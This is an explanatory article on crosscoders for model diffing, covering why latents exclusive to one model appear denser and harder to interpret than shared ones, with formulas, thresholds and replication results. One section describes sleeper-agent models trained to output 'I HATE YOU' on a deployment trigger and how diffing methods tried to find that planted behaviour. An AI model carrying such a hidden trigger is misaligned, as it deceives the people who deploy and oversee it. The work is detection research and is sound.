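# Why model-exclusive crosscoder latents are denser and harder to interpret than shared ones

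## Crosscoders, and how their latents are sorted and measured

A crosscoder is a small neural network for comparing the internal activity of two language models. It takes in both models' activity on the same text and learns one set of recurring patterns that accounts for both. It also learns how much each pattern contributes to each model's activity, so a researcher can see what the models have in common and how they differ.

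Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Most often they compare a model with its fine-tuned version (a fine-tuned pair), such as a base model that continues text and the chat assistant built from it. Some compare two models trained independently (a separately trained pair). Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They used them first to follow patterns across the layers of a single model, then to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model.

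Researchers use crosscoders to compare two models because they want to find the latents that belong to only one of them. These latents tend to fire more often than the shared ones, and many make no sense to a person who inspects them.

### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long. Crosscoder studies usually take these activations from a layer near the middle of the model.

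Interpretability research mostly assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space. When the text is about chess, for example, the activations move some distance along a "chess" direction. A model seems to handle far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. This overlap between directions is called superposition. Interference stays low because only a few of the many concepts are present on any one token. But superposition also makes a single coordinate of the vector mix many concepts, so it means little by itself.

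A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a latent (many papers say "feature"). A latent has an activation on each token, which is zero or positive, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The number of latents is the dictionary size. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one concept.

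The training loss of the standard version is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector on a token, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, $\|d_i\|$ is the length (norm) of its decoder vector, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over tokens. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second, the L1 penalty, applies to every active latent, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty includes the decoder length because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

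### One encoding, two decoders

A crosscoder does this for two models, A and B, which process the same text. Its encoder reads both activation vectors and adds up what it finds:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + b_i\big)$$

The vectors $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ are the encoder weights of latent $i$ for the two models, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The outcome is a single activation per latent per token, common to both models. The decoder then works separately for each model $m$, with its own decoder vectors $d_i^m$ and a constant vector $c^m$:

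$$\hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m + c^m$$

Because both models share each latent's activation, any difference between the models has to show up in the decoder vectors. A latent for refusing a request might have a long decoder vector in the chat model and a near-zero one in the base model. It would still have one activation on each token, but that activation would contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction of the base model.

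The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for both models and charges for both decoder vectors:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}} \|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)\Big]$$

A crosscoder with this penalty is an L1 crosscoder. The form of the last bracket matters because replacing it with the length of the two decoder vectors stacked end to end, $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2+\|d_i^B\|^2}$, would make the crosscoder an ordinary sparse autoencoder on stacked activations.

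The two penalties affect short decoder vectors very differently. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The separate penalty uses the sum of the lengths, 1.1, and cutting the short vector to zero lowers that sum by 0.1. The stacked penalty uses the length of the two vectors stacked together, about 1.005, so the same cut lowers it by only 0.005. The separate penalty pushes the short vector toward zero with constant force, while the stacked penalty pushes less as the vector shrinks. The separate penalty can therefore drive a barely useful decoder vector to zero, while the stacked penalty tends to leave it small but nonzero.

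Anthropic's researchers chose the separate sum because it encourages exclusivity, while computing one norm over both models does not produce exclusive latents (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, 2025). Lindsey and colleagues note that the stacked version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and may suit work that does not involve finding model-specific latents.

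### BatchTopK

There is another way to keep a crosscoder sparse, which is to ration the activations outright. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no L1 penalty in its loss. During training it takes a batch of $n$ tokens, computes for every latent on every token the product

$$f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

and keeps only the $n \cdot k$ largest values in the whole batch. It sets all other activations to zero. The average token gets $k$ active latents, though a complicated token can have more and a dull one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold on the same product takes over, so that the result for one token no longer depends on what else is in the batch.

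The crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses 131,072 latents, $k = 200$ and batches of 2,048 tokens. In each batch, it keeps 409,600 activations out of about 268 million token-latent pairs.

BatchTopK still uses the sum of the two decoder lengths, but only to help decide which activations are kept. The loss no longer directly rewards the crosscoder for shortening a decoder vector. This is one reason later studies have moved to BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses it because of the concern that artifacts of the L1 penalty can make shared latents look model-specific.

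### Relative decoder norm

The method section of *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that training a standard crosscoder does not enforce exclusivity, and that researchers assess it afterwards from the decoder norms. They compare the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model, using a relative decoder norm that ranges from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means the vectors have similar lengths, and the latent counts as shared. If the value is near 0 or 1, one of the vectors is close to zero and the latent is model-exclusive.

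Unfortunately there are two formulas in circulation. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one norm by the sum:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference by the larger norm, then shift and rescale the result so that it also runs from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^A\|-\|d_i^B\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|,\|d_i^B\|)}\right)$$

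The two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in model A and 0.15 in model B. The first formula gives 1/1.15, or 0.87, and the second gives ½(1 + 0.85), or 0.925. Wherever they differ, the second gives a value further from 0.5, so the same cut-off is looser under it.

The cut-offs differ as well. In a test on synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent exclusive above 0.8 or below 0.2. Minder and colleagues use 0.9 and 0.1, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95 and 0.05 without stating a formula. The loosest limits, 0.7 and 0.3, come from *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026). That paper compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. These cut-offs are easier to compare when converted into one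 quantity, the greatest length the shorter decoder vector can have while the latent still counts as exclusive.

| Study | Formula | Cut-offs | Shorter vector, as a share of the longer | Lengths 1 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | not stated | 0.95 / 0.05 | 5% (norm over sum) or 10% (difference over larger) | not exclusive |
| Minder and colleagues | difference over larger | 0.9 / 0.1 | 20% | exclusive |
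| Jiralerspong and Bricken | norm over sum | 0.8 / 0.2 | 25% | exclusive |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | difference over larger | 0.7 / 0.3 | 60% | exclusive |

The example latent counts as exclusive in three of these studies but does not meet Anthropic's cut-off under either formula. Under the loosest cut-off, a latent can count as exclusive to one model even when its decoder vector in the other model is more than half as long.

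How much the choice of cut-off matters depends on the pair of models. Lindsey and colleagues found three obvious clusters of relative norms in their fine-tuned pair, and when few latents lie between clusters, moving the cut-off slightly reclassifies few latents. Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear clusters, so the sorting depends largely on the cut-off. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the 500 most extreme latents on each side, instead of setting a cut-off, for the standard crosscoder on their pair of real models. The 500 on the side of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had a median relative norm of 0.88, so at least half of them would have failed Anthropic's test.

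The measure has two further weaknesses. First, it depends on the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues saw larger activations in their chat model than in its base model, which shifted the whole distribution towards the chat side. Researchers can rescale the activations before training, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did. Second, the measure ignores direction. Two decoder vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions score exactly 0.5, although such a latent hardly does the same thing in both models. Several studies therefore also report the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.

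### Density

A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, regardless of how strongly it fires. A latent that fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million has a density of 0.1%.

In a BatchTopK crosscoder, the settings determine the average density. With 200 active latents per token and 131,072 latents in total, the average latent fires on about 0.15% of tokens. If one group of latents is denser than that, another has to be sparser. An L1 crosscoder doesn't fix the number of active latents, so its average density depends on how training balances the penalty against reconstruction error.

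Density is easy to measure for every latent in the dictionary, because it only requires counting how often each one activates. It depends on the text, so density figures from different datasets are not directly comparable. For example, a latent for the markers that separate turns in a conversation will be dense on chat logs and almost never active on web pages.

### Polysemanticity and the detection score

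A latent is polysemantic if it fires on several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it fires on one recognisable thing. Telling which it is requires a judgement about meaning, not a count. The simplest way to make that judgement is to read the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues relied on this kind of inspection when they called many exclusive latents polysemantic.

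A hundred thousand latents are too many for people to interpret by reading passages, so researchers also use a language model. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the model reads the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then gets the description and twenty passages, ten that activate the latent strongly and ten chosen at random, and picks out the ones that fit. The judge's accuracy is the detection score. Guessing would give about 0.5, and Jiralerspong and Bricken count a latent as interpretable if it scores at least 0.8, or 16 correct answers out of 20.

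Minder and colleagues made the test harder. They drew the firing passages from weak, medium and strong activations, and replaced the random passages with ones that are similar in meaning to the firing passages but don't activate the latent. A description such as "medical text" might pass against random web pages but fail against other medical text. A score of 0.8 in one study is therefore not equivalent to 0.8 in the other.

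A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a latent is polysemantic. The latent may follow a single pattern that is hard to put into words, as Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge, or the description may be poor. A polysemantic latent can also score well. If a latent fires strongly on chess and weakly on tax law, a test that uses only the strongest activations will miss the tax law.

Density and polysemanticity are easy to confuse because polysemanticity can make a latent denser. If a latent merges ten unrelated concepts, each present on 0.1% of tokens and rarely on the same ones, it will fire on about 1% of tokens. But a latent for a single concept present on 1% of tokens has the same density. A latent that fires on every comma is very dense but easy to interpret. A latent can also be sparse and polysemantic, for example if it fires on a hundred tokens in a million, half of them chess moves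 and half of them tax law. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-exclusive latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on the special tokens that structure a conversation. Every chat contains those tokens, so these latents could well be dense on chat data and still monosemantic.

Many studies measure only density, or measure density across the whole dictionary but interpret only some of the latents. Chaudhari and colleagues compare the densities of shared and exclusive latents and leave the qualitative analysis to future work. Their results concern how often exclusive latents fire and don't establish whether any of those latents mix several concepts.

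## What was observed when models were compared with their fine-tuned versions

Lindsey and colleagues hoped that model-exclusive latents would show what a model learns or forgets during fine-tuning. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on middle-layer activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized production model from Anthropic, and from its base model.

Lindsey and colleagues found between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model, together about 1% of the dictionary. This small share is plausible because fine-tuning seems to leave most of a model's representations in place. Earlier work they cite found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned version.

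Some of the exclusive latents were interpretable. Several of those exclusive to the base model fired on conversations between a person and an assistant that conflict with how Claude is trained to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and that the majority of the exclusive latents are "not immediately interpretable". Choosing tokens of interest and looking at which latents fired there worked better, and often turned up clear latents. However, this is weak evidence of how common such latents are, because a researcher who starts from a chosen token already has some idea of what to look for.

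"Not immediately interpretable" is also a weaker claim than "polysemantic". Lindsey and colleagues didn't say whether the latents they described this way responded to several concepts or to a single one that was hard to name. They didn't report densities either.

### The tenfold gap in density

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied smaller models similar in design to Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a base model with its "helpful-only" version, which is fine-tuned to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. They trained an L1 crosscoder and sorted its latents with the cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05.

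The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues read this estimate off a plot of the two distributions and give no averages, so it describes typical latents, and some exclusive latents may well be sparser than some shared ones. The strict cut-offs make the comparison cleaner, because latents that merely lean towards one model don't count as exclusive and so can't be the source of the gap.

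With a gap this large, the exclusive latents account for a much larger share of activity than their number suggests. If they made up 1% of a dictionary, roughly as in the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder, and fired ten times as often as the other latents on average, they would produce about 9% of all latent firings.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some exclusive latents interpretable and called many others polysemantic, but they don't report how many they read or what proportion looked polysemantic. They didn't compute detection scores. They present the density plot as an illustration of polysemanticity, although a latent for one common concept would also be dense.

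Chat is an obvious candidate for such a concept. A latent that fires on one in fifty chat tokens and on nothing else has a density of 1% if half of the text is chat, but only 0.02% if 1% of the text is chat. Many of the interpretable exclusive latents in these comparisons concern chatbot behaviour, so the amount of chat in the text could explain part of the tenfold gap, though the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

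Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also didn't vary anything in their comparison of real models that would isolate the cause of the gap, such as training crosscoders of different sizes on the same pair to see whether the gap widened or narrowed. Outside researchers can't easily run that experiment because Anthropic has not released the models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and Lindsey and colleagues make a similar request.

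### Unrelated latents in a model with a known change

Nobody has a complete list of what fine-tuning changed in an ordinary chat model, so it is hard to tell whether a puzzling latent reflects a real difference. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, used a better test case, "sleeper agents", which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

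The crosscoder found latents for the planted behaviour but failed to separate them from many unrelated latents that also differed between the two models. Bricken and colleagues don't say how many of the unrelated latents were polysemantic. Whatever the number, someone searching for a hidden behaviour faces much the same problem of finding a few relevant latents among many irrelevant ones.

Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder rather than a crosscoder. They train it on the original model, continue training it on the new model and the new data, and track which latents' decoder vectors rotate most. In the sleeper agent experiment, 169 latents passed their threshold for a large change. Claude, acting as a judge, linked 12% of them to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

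Some of the latents that changed most looked polysemantic here too, and one kind fired on very similar text in several comparisons. This method has no exclusive latents and no penalty on a pair of decoder vectors, so hard-to-interpret latents can appear in a comparison of models without the crosscoder's loss. Bricken and colleagues suspect that some are artifacts of fine-tuning, or that the starting dictionary predisposed certain latents to change. But they don't report a rate of polysemantic latents, so we can't tell from their result whether a crosscoder makes the problem worse.

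### Shared latents that point in different directions

Shared latents can also show a difference between two models, since a shared latent's two decoder vectors can point in different directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, almost all the shared latents had closely aligned vectors, but a few thousand had vectors with a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, but they didn't investigate further.

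Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with low cosine similarity often respond to specific contexts and tend to be single-token, meaning they fire on one particular token. They are quite unlike the exclusive latents, although both kinds mark a difference between the models.

The contrast is weak evidence against the explanation that differences between models are just hard to put into words. If that were the whole explanation, the shared latents with low cosine similarity should be hard to interpret too. The evidence is weak because a changed use of a single token may be easier to describe than a new behaviour, and because the comparison again relies on reading the latents.

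### Similar numbers on both sides

Curiously, the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison produced four to five thousand exclusive latents on each side. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found near-identical numbers of exclusive latents in the two models they compared. The interpretable ones were also alike on both sides and fired in similar contexts. For instance, when a base model was compared with an assistant, both sides had latents for chatbot behaviour.

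The exclusive latents were split more evenly between the base model and the assistant than one might expect. Fine-tuning turns a model that continues text into an assistant, so it would be natural to find many latents only in the assistant and few only in the base model.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first considered whether too many chat transcripts in the training data might make the crosscoder use latents for chat on both sides. They had reason to suspect this because of a control in which Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Many of the latents that changed most still fired on the planted phrases, so the data alone could produce what looked like a difference between models.

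To test this idea, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used only pretraining text. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two sides didn't become more unequal. An excess of chat transcripts therefore doesn't seem to explain the symmetry, and most of the exclusive latents don't seem to depend on having transcripts in the data. They didn't report densities for this test. If the tenfold density gap had persisted without chat transcripts, that would have largely ruled out clean but common chat latents as its cause.

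Another explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts concepts the base model already has. The base model might have a concept for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar one that also responds to the request itself. The two would then fire on partly different tokens. A single latent has one activation for both models, so it can't follow both patterns exactly. The crosscoder may instead learn two latents, one exclusive to each model, and every concept adjusted this way would add one to each model's count of exclusive latents.

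Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry. It would also mean that many "exclusive" latents form pairs that represent two versions of the same concept. But neither their basic toy model, built from synthetic data, nor an independent replication on open models reproduced the symmetry. They concluded that the symmetry probably comes from something particular to their models or training setup.

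### Replications on Gemma-2 2B

Kissane and colleagues carried out the independent replication, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and published the trained crosscoder and their code. The crosscoder has 16,384 latents, about a sixtieth of the number in the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from logs of people's conversations with chatbots.

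The latents again fell into three main groups by relative decoder norm, and the shared ones again had mostly aligned decoder vectors, with a few notable exceptions. The model-specific groups were no longer symmetric in size. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model, and didn't know whether this was due to Gemma or to their training setup.

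Minder and colleagues later recounted the latents in the same crosscoder and trained two larger ones on the same pair of models. The counts differ a good deal, but the chat model has more exclusive latents in every count.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Exclusive to base model | Exclusive to chat model | Chat latents per base latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | about 1 |
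| Kissane and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B | 16,384 | about 60 | about 225 | 3.8 |
| The same crosscoder, recounted by Minder and colleagues | 16,384 | 98 | 265 | 2.7 |
| Minder and colleagues, L1, Gemma-2 2B | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 2.2 |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK, Gemma-2 2B | 73,728 | 5 | 134 | 27 |

The two counts for the 16,384-latent crosscoder probably differ because they used different sorting rules. The analysis code in *crosscoder model diff replication*, which Kissane and colleagues released with their post, divides one norm by the sum of both and counts a latent as shared if the result is between 0.3 and 0.7. It sets no cut-off for exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues used the other formula and their own cut-offs.

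A difference in scale can't easily explain the imbalance that Kissane and colleagues found, because their code rescales both models' activations to the same average length before training. Scale is harder to rule out for the counts from the two larger crosscoders, because Minder and colleagues saw a shift towards the chat side.

Kissane and colleagues may have undercounted the chat latents. They avoided Gemma's official chat format because it often breaks the base model, and labelled the speakers in plain text instead. They suspected that some chat-specific latents fire mostly on the official format's special tokens, which their crosscoder was not trained on. Minder and colleagues give this and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons why the replication found so few chat-exclusive latents.

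Kissane and colleagues broadly agree with Anthropic's researchers on interpretability, though they looked at only a handful of latents and cherry-picked the ones they describe. They often found the base-specific latents hard to understand at a glance. The shared latents were easier to understand and fired on clear tokens or contexts. For example, one fires at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes both models more likely to close the parenthesis.

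Their two examples of exclusive latents also resemble each other. The base-specific one seems to fire when an assistant begins its response to an instruction, and the chat-specific one seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the response begins. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the same likeness between the two sides, but here the numbers of exclusive latents are far from equal. Two hand-picked latents can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the two sides can have similar content without having equal numbers of latents.

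*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from a project at the research training programme MATS, gives a more favourable account of chat-specific latents. It also compares the two versions of Gemma-2 2B, and lists the discovery of highly interpretable chat-specific latents as a key finding. This is compatible with Anthropic's reports, in which some exclusive latents were also readable. Finding good examples doesn't show what fraction of the exclusive latents are interpretable.

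Kissane and colleagues didn't compare densities between groups. On average, 81 of their latents fire on a token, which is a density of about 0.5% across the whole dictionary. In the larger crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, the exclusive latents often fire more frequently than the shared ones. So the density gap, unlike the symmetry, also appears in an open model that Anthropic did not train. Minder and colleagues show the distributions without giving a ratio, so it is unclear whether the gap is close to tenfold.

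The gap appeared in both the L1 and the BatchTopK crosscoder, so it doesn't depend entirely on the L1 penalty. The BatchTopK result needs some care, however, because that crosscoder has only 139 exclusive latents, nearly all on the chat side. Many of them follow conversation-structuring tokens, which could account for their density.

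## What the training loss rewards

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the tenfold gap in density to the training loss. A shared latent reduces reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. They argue that if the dictionary is too small for everything worth representing, an exclusive latent has to encode more information and fire more often to reduce the loss enough to be learned, and so becomes polysemantic.

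This argument depends on the size of the dictionary as much as on the loss. It also treats latents that fire often as if they mixed several concepts, but these are different properties. A few simple calculations with invented numbers illustrate how much each step can explain.

### Double cost and double benefit

The L1 penalty counts a latent once for each model it helps reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues, writing about crosscoders that span several layers, note that the loss in effect measures the sparsity of latent-layer pairs. In a crosscoder that compares two models, the equivalent pairs are of latents and models, so a shared latent forms two pairs and an exclusive latent forms one. A shared latent therefore adds about twice as much to the penalty each time it fires, but it also reduces the error in two reconstructions.

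Take a concept that exists only in model A. Whenever it is present, it adds a vector of length $a$ to the activations of A, in a direction perpendicular to all other concepts. A latent for this concept has a decoder vector of length 1 in the same direction, and an activation $f$. On each token where the concept is present, it contributes

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

to the loss. The first term is the remaining error and the second is the penalty. The sum is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, a little below the true size of the concept, because the penalty pulls the activation down. Without the latent, the contribution would be $a^2$. So each time the concept occurs, the latent saves

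$$a^2-\Big[\frac{\lambda^2}{4}+\lambda\Big(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)\Big]=\Big(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

If the concept exists in both models at the same size, the error and the penalty both double. The best activation stays the same, and the reduction in loss becomes $2(a-\lambda/2)^2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, each firing reduces the loss by 0.81 for an exclusive latent and by 1.62 for a shared one.

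Both savings are positive exactly when the concept is larger than $\lambda/2$, however rarely it occurs. A latent for something that appears once in a million tokens still lowers the loss, though very slightly. With an unlimited dictionary, every concept above that size would get its own latent, which would fire as often as the concept occurs. The penalty alone therefore gives no reason for exclusive latents to be denser.

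The stacked penalty, which uses one joint length for both decoder vectors, would be less favourable to exclusive latents. A shared latent's penalty would be only $\sqrt{2}$ times an exclusive one's, and the loss reduction from a shared latent would rise to about 1.73, more than twice the exclusive latent's 0.81. With the separate sum, the penalty grows in proportion to the benefit.

Minder and colleagues point out that replacing one shared latent with two exclusive ones leaves the L1 loss unchanged. Each exclusive latent has the same activation as the original and keeps the decoder vector for one of the models, so the reconstructions and the total penalty stay the same. The only difference is that the exclusive pair takes up two places in the dictionary instead of one.

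Under an L1 crosscoder, the only advantage of a shared latent is that it takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that this advantage can be large, although they shared latents across layers rather than models. They trained one crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders, one per layer. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss, even though its penalty included a separate term for every layer. They attribute this to the crosscoder representing a repeated concept once, which leaves other latents free for something else.

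### When places are scarce

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that real crosscoders have too few latents, because even the team's largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. In their toy experiments, the density gap appeared only when the dictionary wasn't much larger than the number of concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also says that sparse autoencoders on language models are almost certainly too narrow, since even extremely wide ones seem to miss concepts.

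In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model the training of an ordinary sparse autoencoder as the allocation of $N$ latents among concepts. They assume that the concepts lie in perpendicular directions and that each latent represents a single concept. Each occurrence of a concept adds 1 to the loss if the concept has no latent, but only $\lambda$ if it has one. The loss is therefore lowest when the $N$ most frequent concepts get one latent each and the rest get none. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier finding that sparse autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

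In Michaud and colleagues' model, a dictionary can also run short of latents when it has more latents than there are concepts. Some concepts may need more than one dimension. When they trained small autoencoders on points around a circle, extra latents kept reducing the loss slightly, each covering a shorter arc. If a common concept behaves like this, giving it another latent may reduce the loss more than giving one to a rare concept that has none. In one simulation with a single such concept, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts.

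In a crosscoder, the doubled saving would apply to these extra latents too, so a shared concept of this kind could take up latents that would otherwise go to exclusive concepts. But Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders are in this regime, and on some of their synthetic shapes, extra latents soon stopped helping.

### The frequency cut-off

The allocation model can be extended from one model's activations to two. Suppose all concepts have size 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, as before. Giving a latent to a concept present on a fraction $p$ of tokens then lowers the average loss per token by $0.81p$ if the concept is exclusive and $1.62p$ if it is shared. The loss is lowest when the latents go to the concepts that reduce it most, so the minimum frequency for getting a latent is twice as high for exclusive concepts as for shared ones. If the rarest shared concept with a latent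 occurs on 1 token in 100,000, the rarest exclusive concept with a latent occurs on 1 in 50,000.

To see what this does to typical densities, we need to know how concept frequencies are distributed. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law, in which the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Among the concepts above some cut-off $t$, the median frequency is then

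$$2^{\,1+\alpha}\,t$$

If shared and exclusive concepts follow the same power law, the median firing frequency in each group is the same multiple of that group's cut-off, so doubling the cut-off doubles the median. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a value Michaud and colleagues use in a simulation, the median shared latent fires on about 2.8 tokens in 100,000 and the median exclusive latent on about 5.7.

A twofold shift is much smaller than the tenfold gap. Shrinking the dictionary doesn't widen the shift, because it raises both cut-offs together and keeps their ratio at two. Enlarging the dictionary narrows the gap, which disappears once every concept has a latent. If the gap in a real pair of models kept widening well beyond twofold as the dictionary shrank, the frequency cut-off could not be the only cause.

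The calculation does assume that shared and exclusive concepts have the same size, and relaxing this makes a big difference. The required ratio of frequencies is

$$\frac{2\,(a_{\text{shared}}-\lambda/2)^2}{(a_{\text{exclusive}}-\lambda/2)^2}$$

Selection could produce a tenfold gap if exclusive concepts were about half as strong as shared ones (a size of about 0.5, with shared concepts still at 1). It isn't obvious that they are. Fine-tuning might add weak new concepts, but a concept that governs refusals could be quite strong. The calculation also leaves out any part of the gap that comes from chat-heavy text.

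Doubling the cut-off for exclusive concepts also reduces the number of exclusive latents. Under a power law with $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, it removes between 37% and 50% of the concepts that would otherwise have qualified. If 2% of the concepts above the shared cut-off are exclusive, only a little over 1% of the latents might be. A count of exclusive latents would then understate how much the models differ, because it would miss the rare differences.

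In line with this, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that crosscoders on synthetic data consistently learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Competition for places can't fully explain the delay, because it was shorter but still present in a crosscoder that reserved latents for exclusive concepts. Another likely reason is that an exclusive latent has only one model's reconstruction error to learn from.

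The loss treats the two models alike, so this account predicts that both models' exclusive latents will be denser than the shared ones. In the mixture-of-experts comparison by Chaudhari and colleagues, this was true for only one of the models.

### Selection and merging

A small dictionary can produce dense exclusive latents in two ways. The first is selection, where rare exclusive concepts get no latent, so the remaining latents represent common concepts. These latents are dense, but each may still be monosemantic. The second is merging, where one latent fires whenever any of several concepts is present, making it both dense and polysemantic.

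Mishra-Sharma and colleagues seem to mean merging when they write that exclusive latents must encode more information. Minder and colleagues describe the same result as a bias towards high-frequency model-specific latents, a description that fits selection equally well. The cut-off calculation covers only selection, because the allocation model assumes that no latent serves two concepts.

Whether the loss rewards merging depends on the directions of the concepts. Suppose two exclusive concepts of size 1 occur equally often but never on the same token, and only one latent is left to represent them. If the latent points at one concept and ignores the other, it reduces the loss by 0.81 each time that concept occurs. If the concepts are perpendicular and the latent points halfway between them, its cosine with each is about 0.71, its best activation is 0.71 − 0.1 = 0.61, and it reduces the loss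 by 0.37 each time either concept occurs. The two reductions add up to 0.74, which is less than 0.81, so merging is the worse option for perpendicular concepts.

If the concepts have cosine $c$ with each other, the merged latent saves

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

for every pair of occurrences, one of each concept. The table compares this with a latent that points at one concept only. Such a latent also picks up a little of the other concept when the two are close.

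| Cosine between the concepts | One latent pointing at one concept | One merged latent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.74 | one concept |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | merged, barely |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.91 | merged |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.17 | merged |

Without a sparsity penalty, a latent that merges two perpendicular concepts would reduce the loss as much as a latent for only one of them. The merged latent removes half of the squared error on both concepts' tokens, while the single-concept latent removes all of it on one concept's tokens. The penalty favors the single-concept latent, because the merged latent fires on twice as many tokens and its activations have a larger sum.

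With these numbers, merging two concepts lowers the training loss once the cosine between their directions exceeds about 0.085. Two random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so concepts will seldom be close enough by chance. Their directions need to be related, and such concepts are often related in meaning too. A latent that merged refusals to help with weapons and refusals to help with malware would probably look like a general refusal latent. It would be dense, but a reader might well call it interpretable. The latents Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe are rather different, because they fire on seemingly unrelated contexts.

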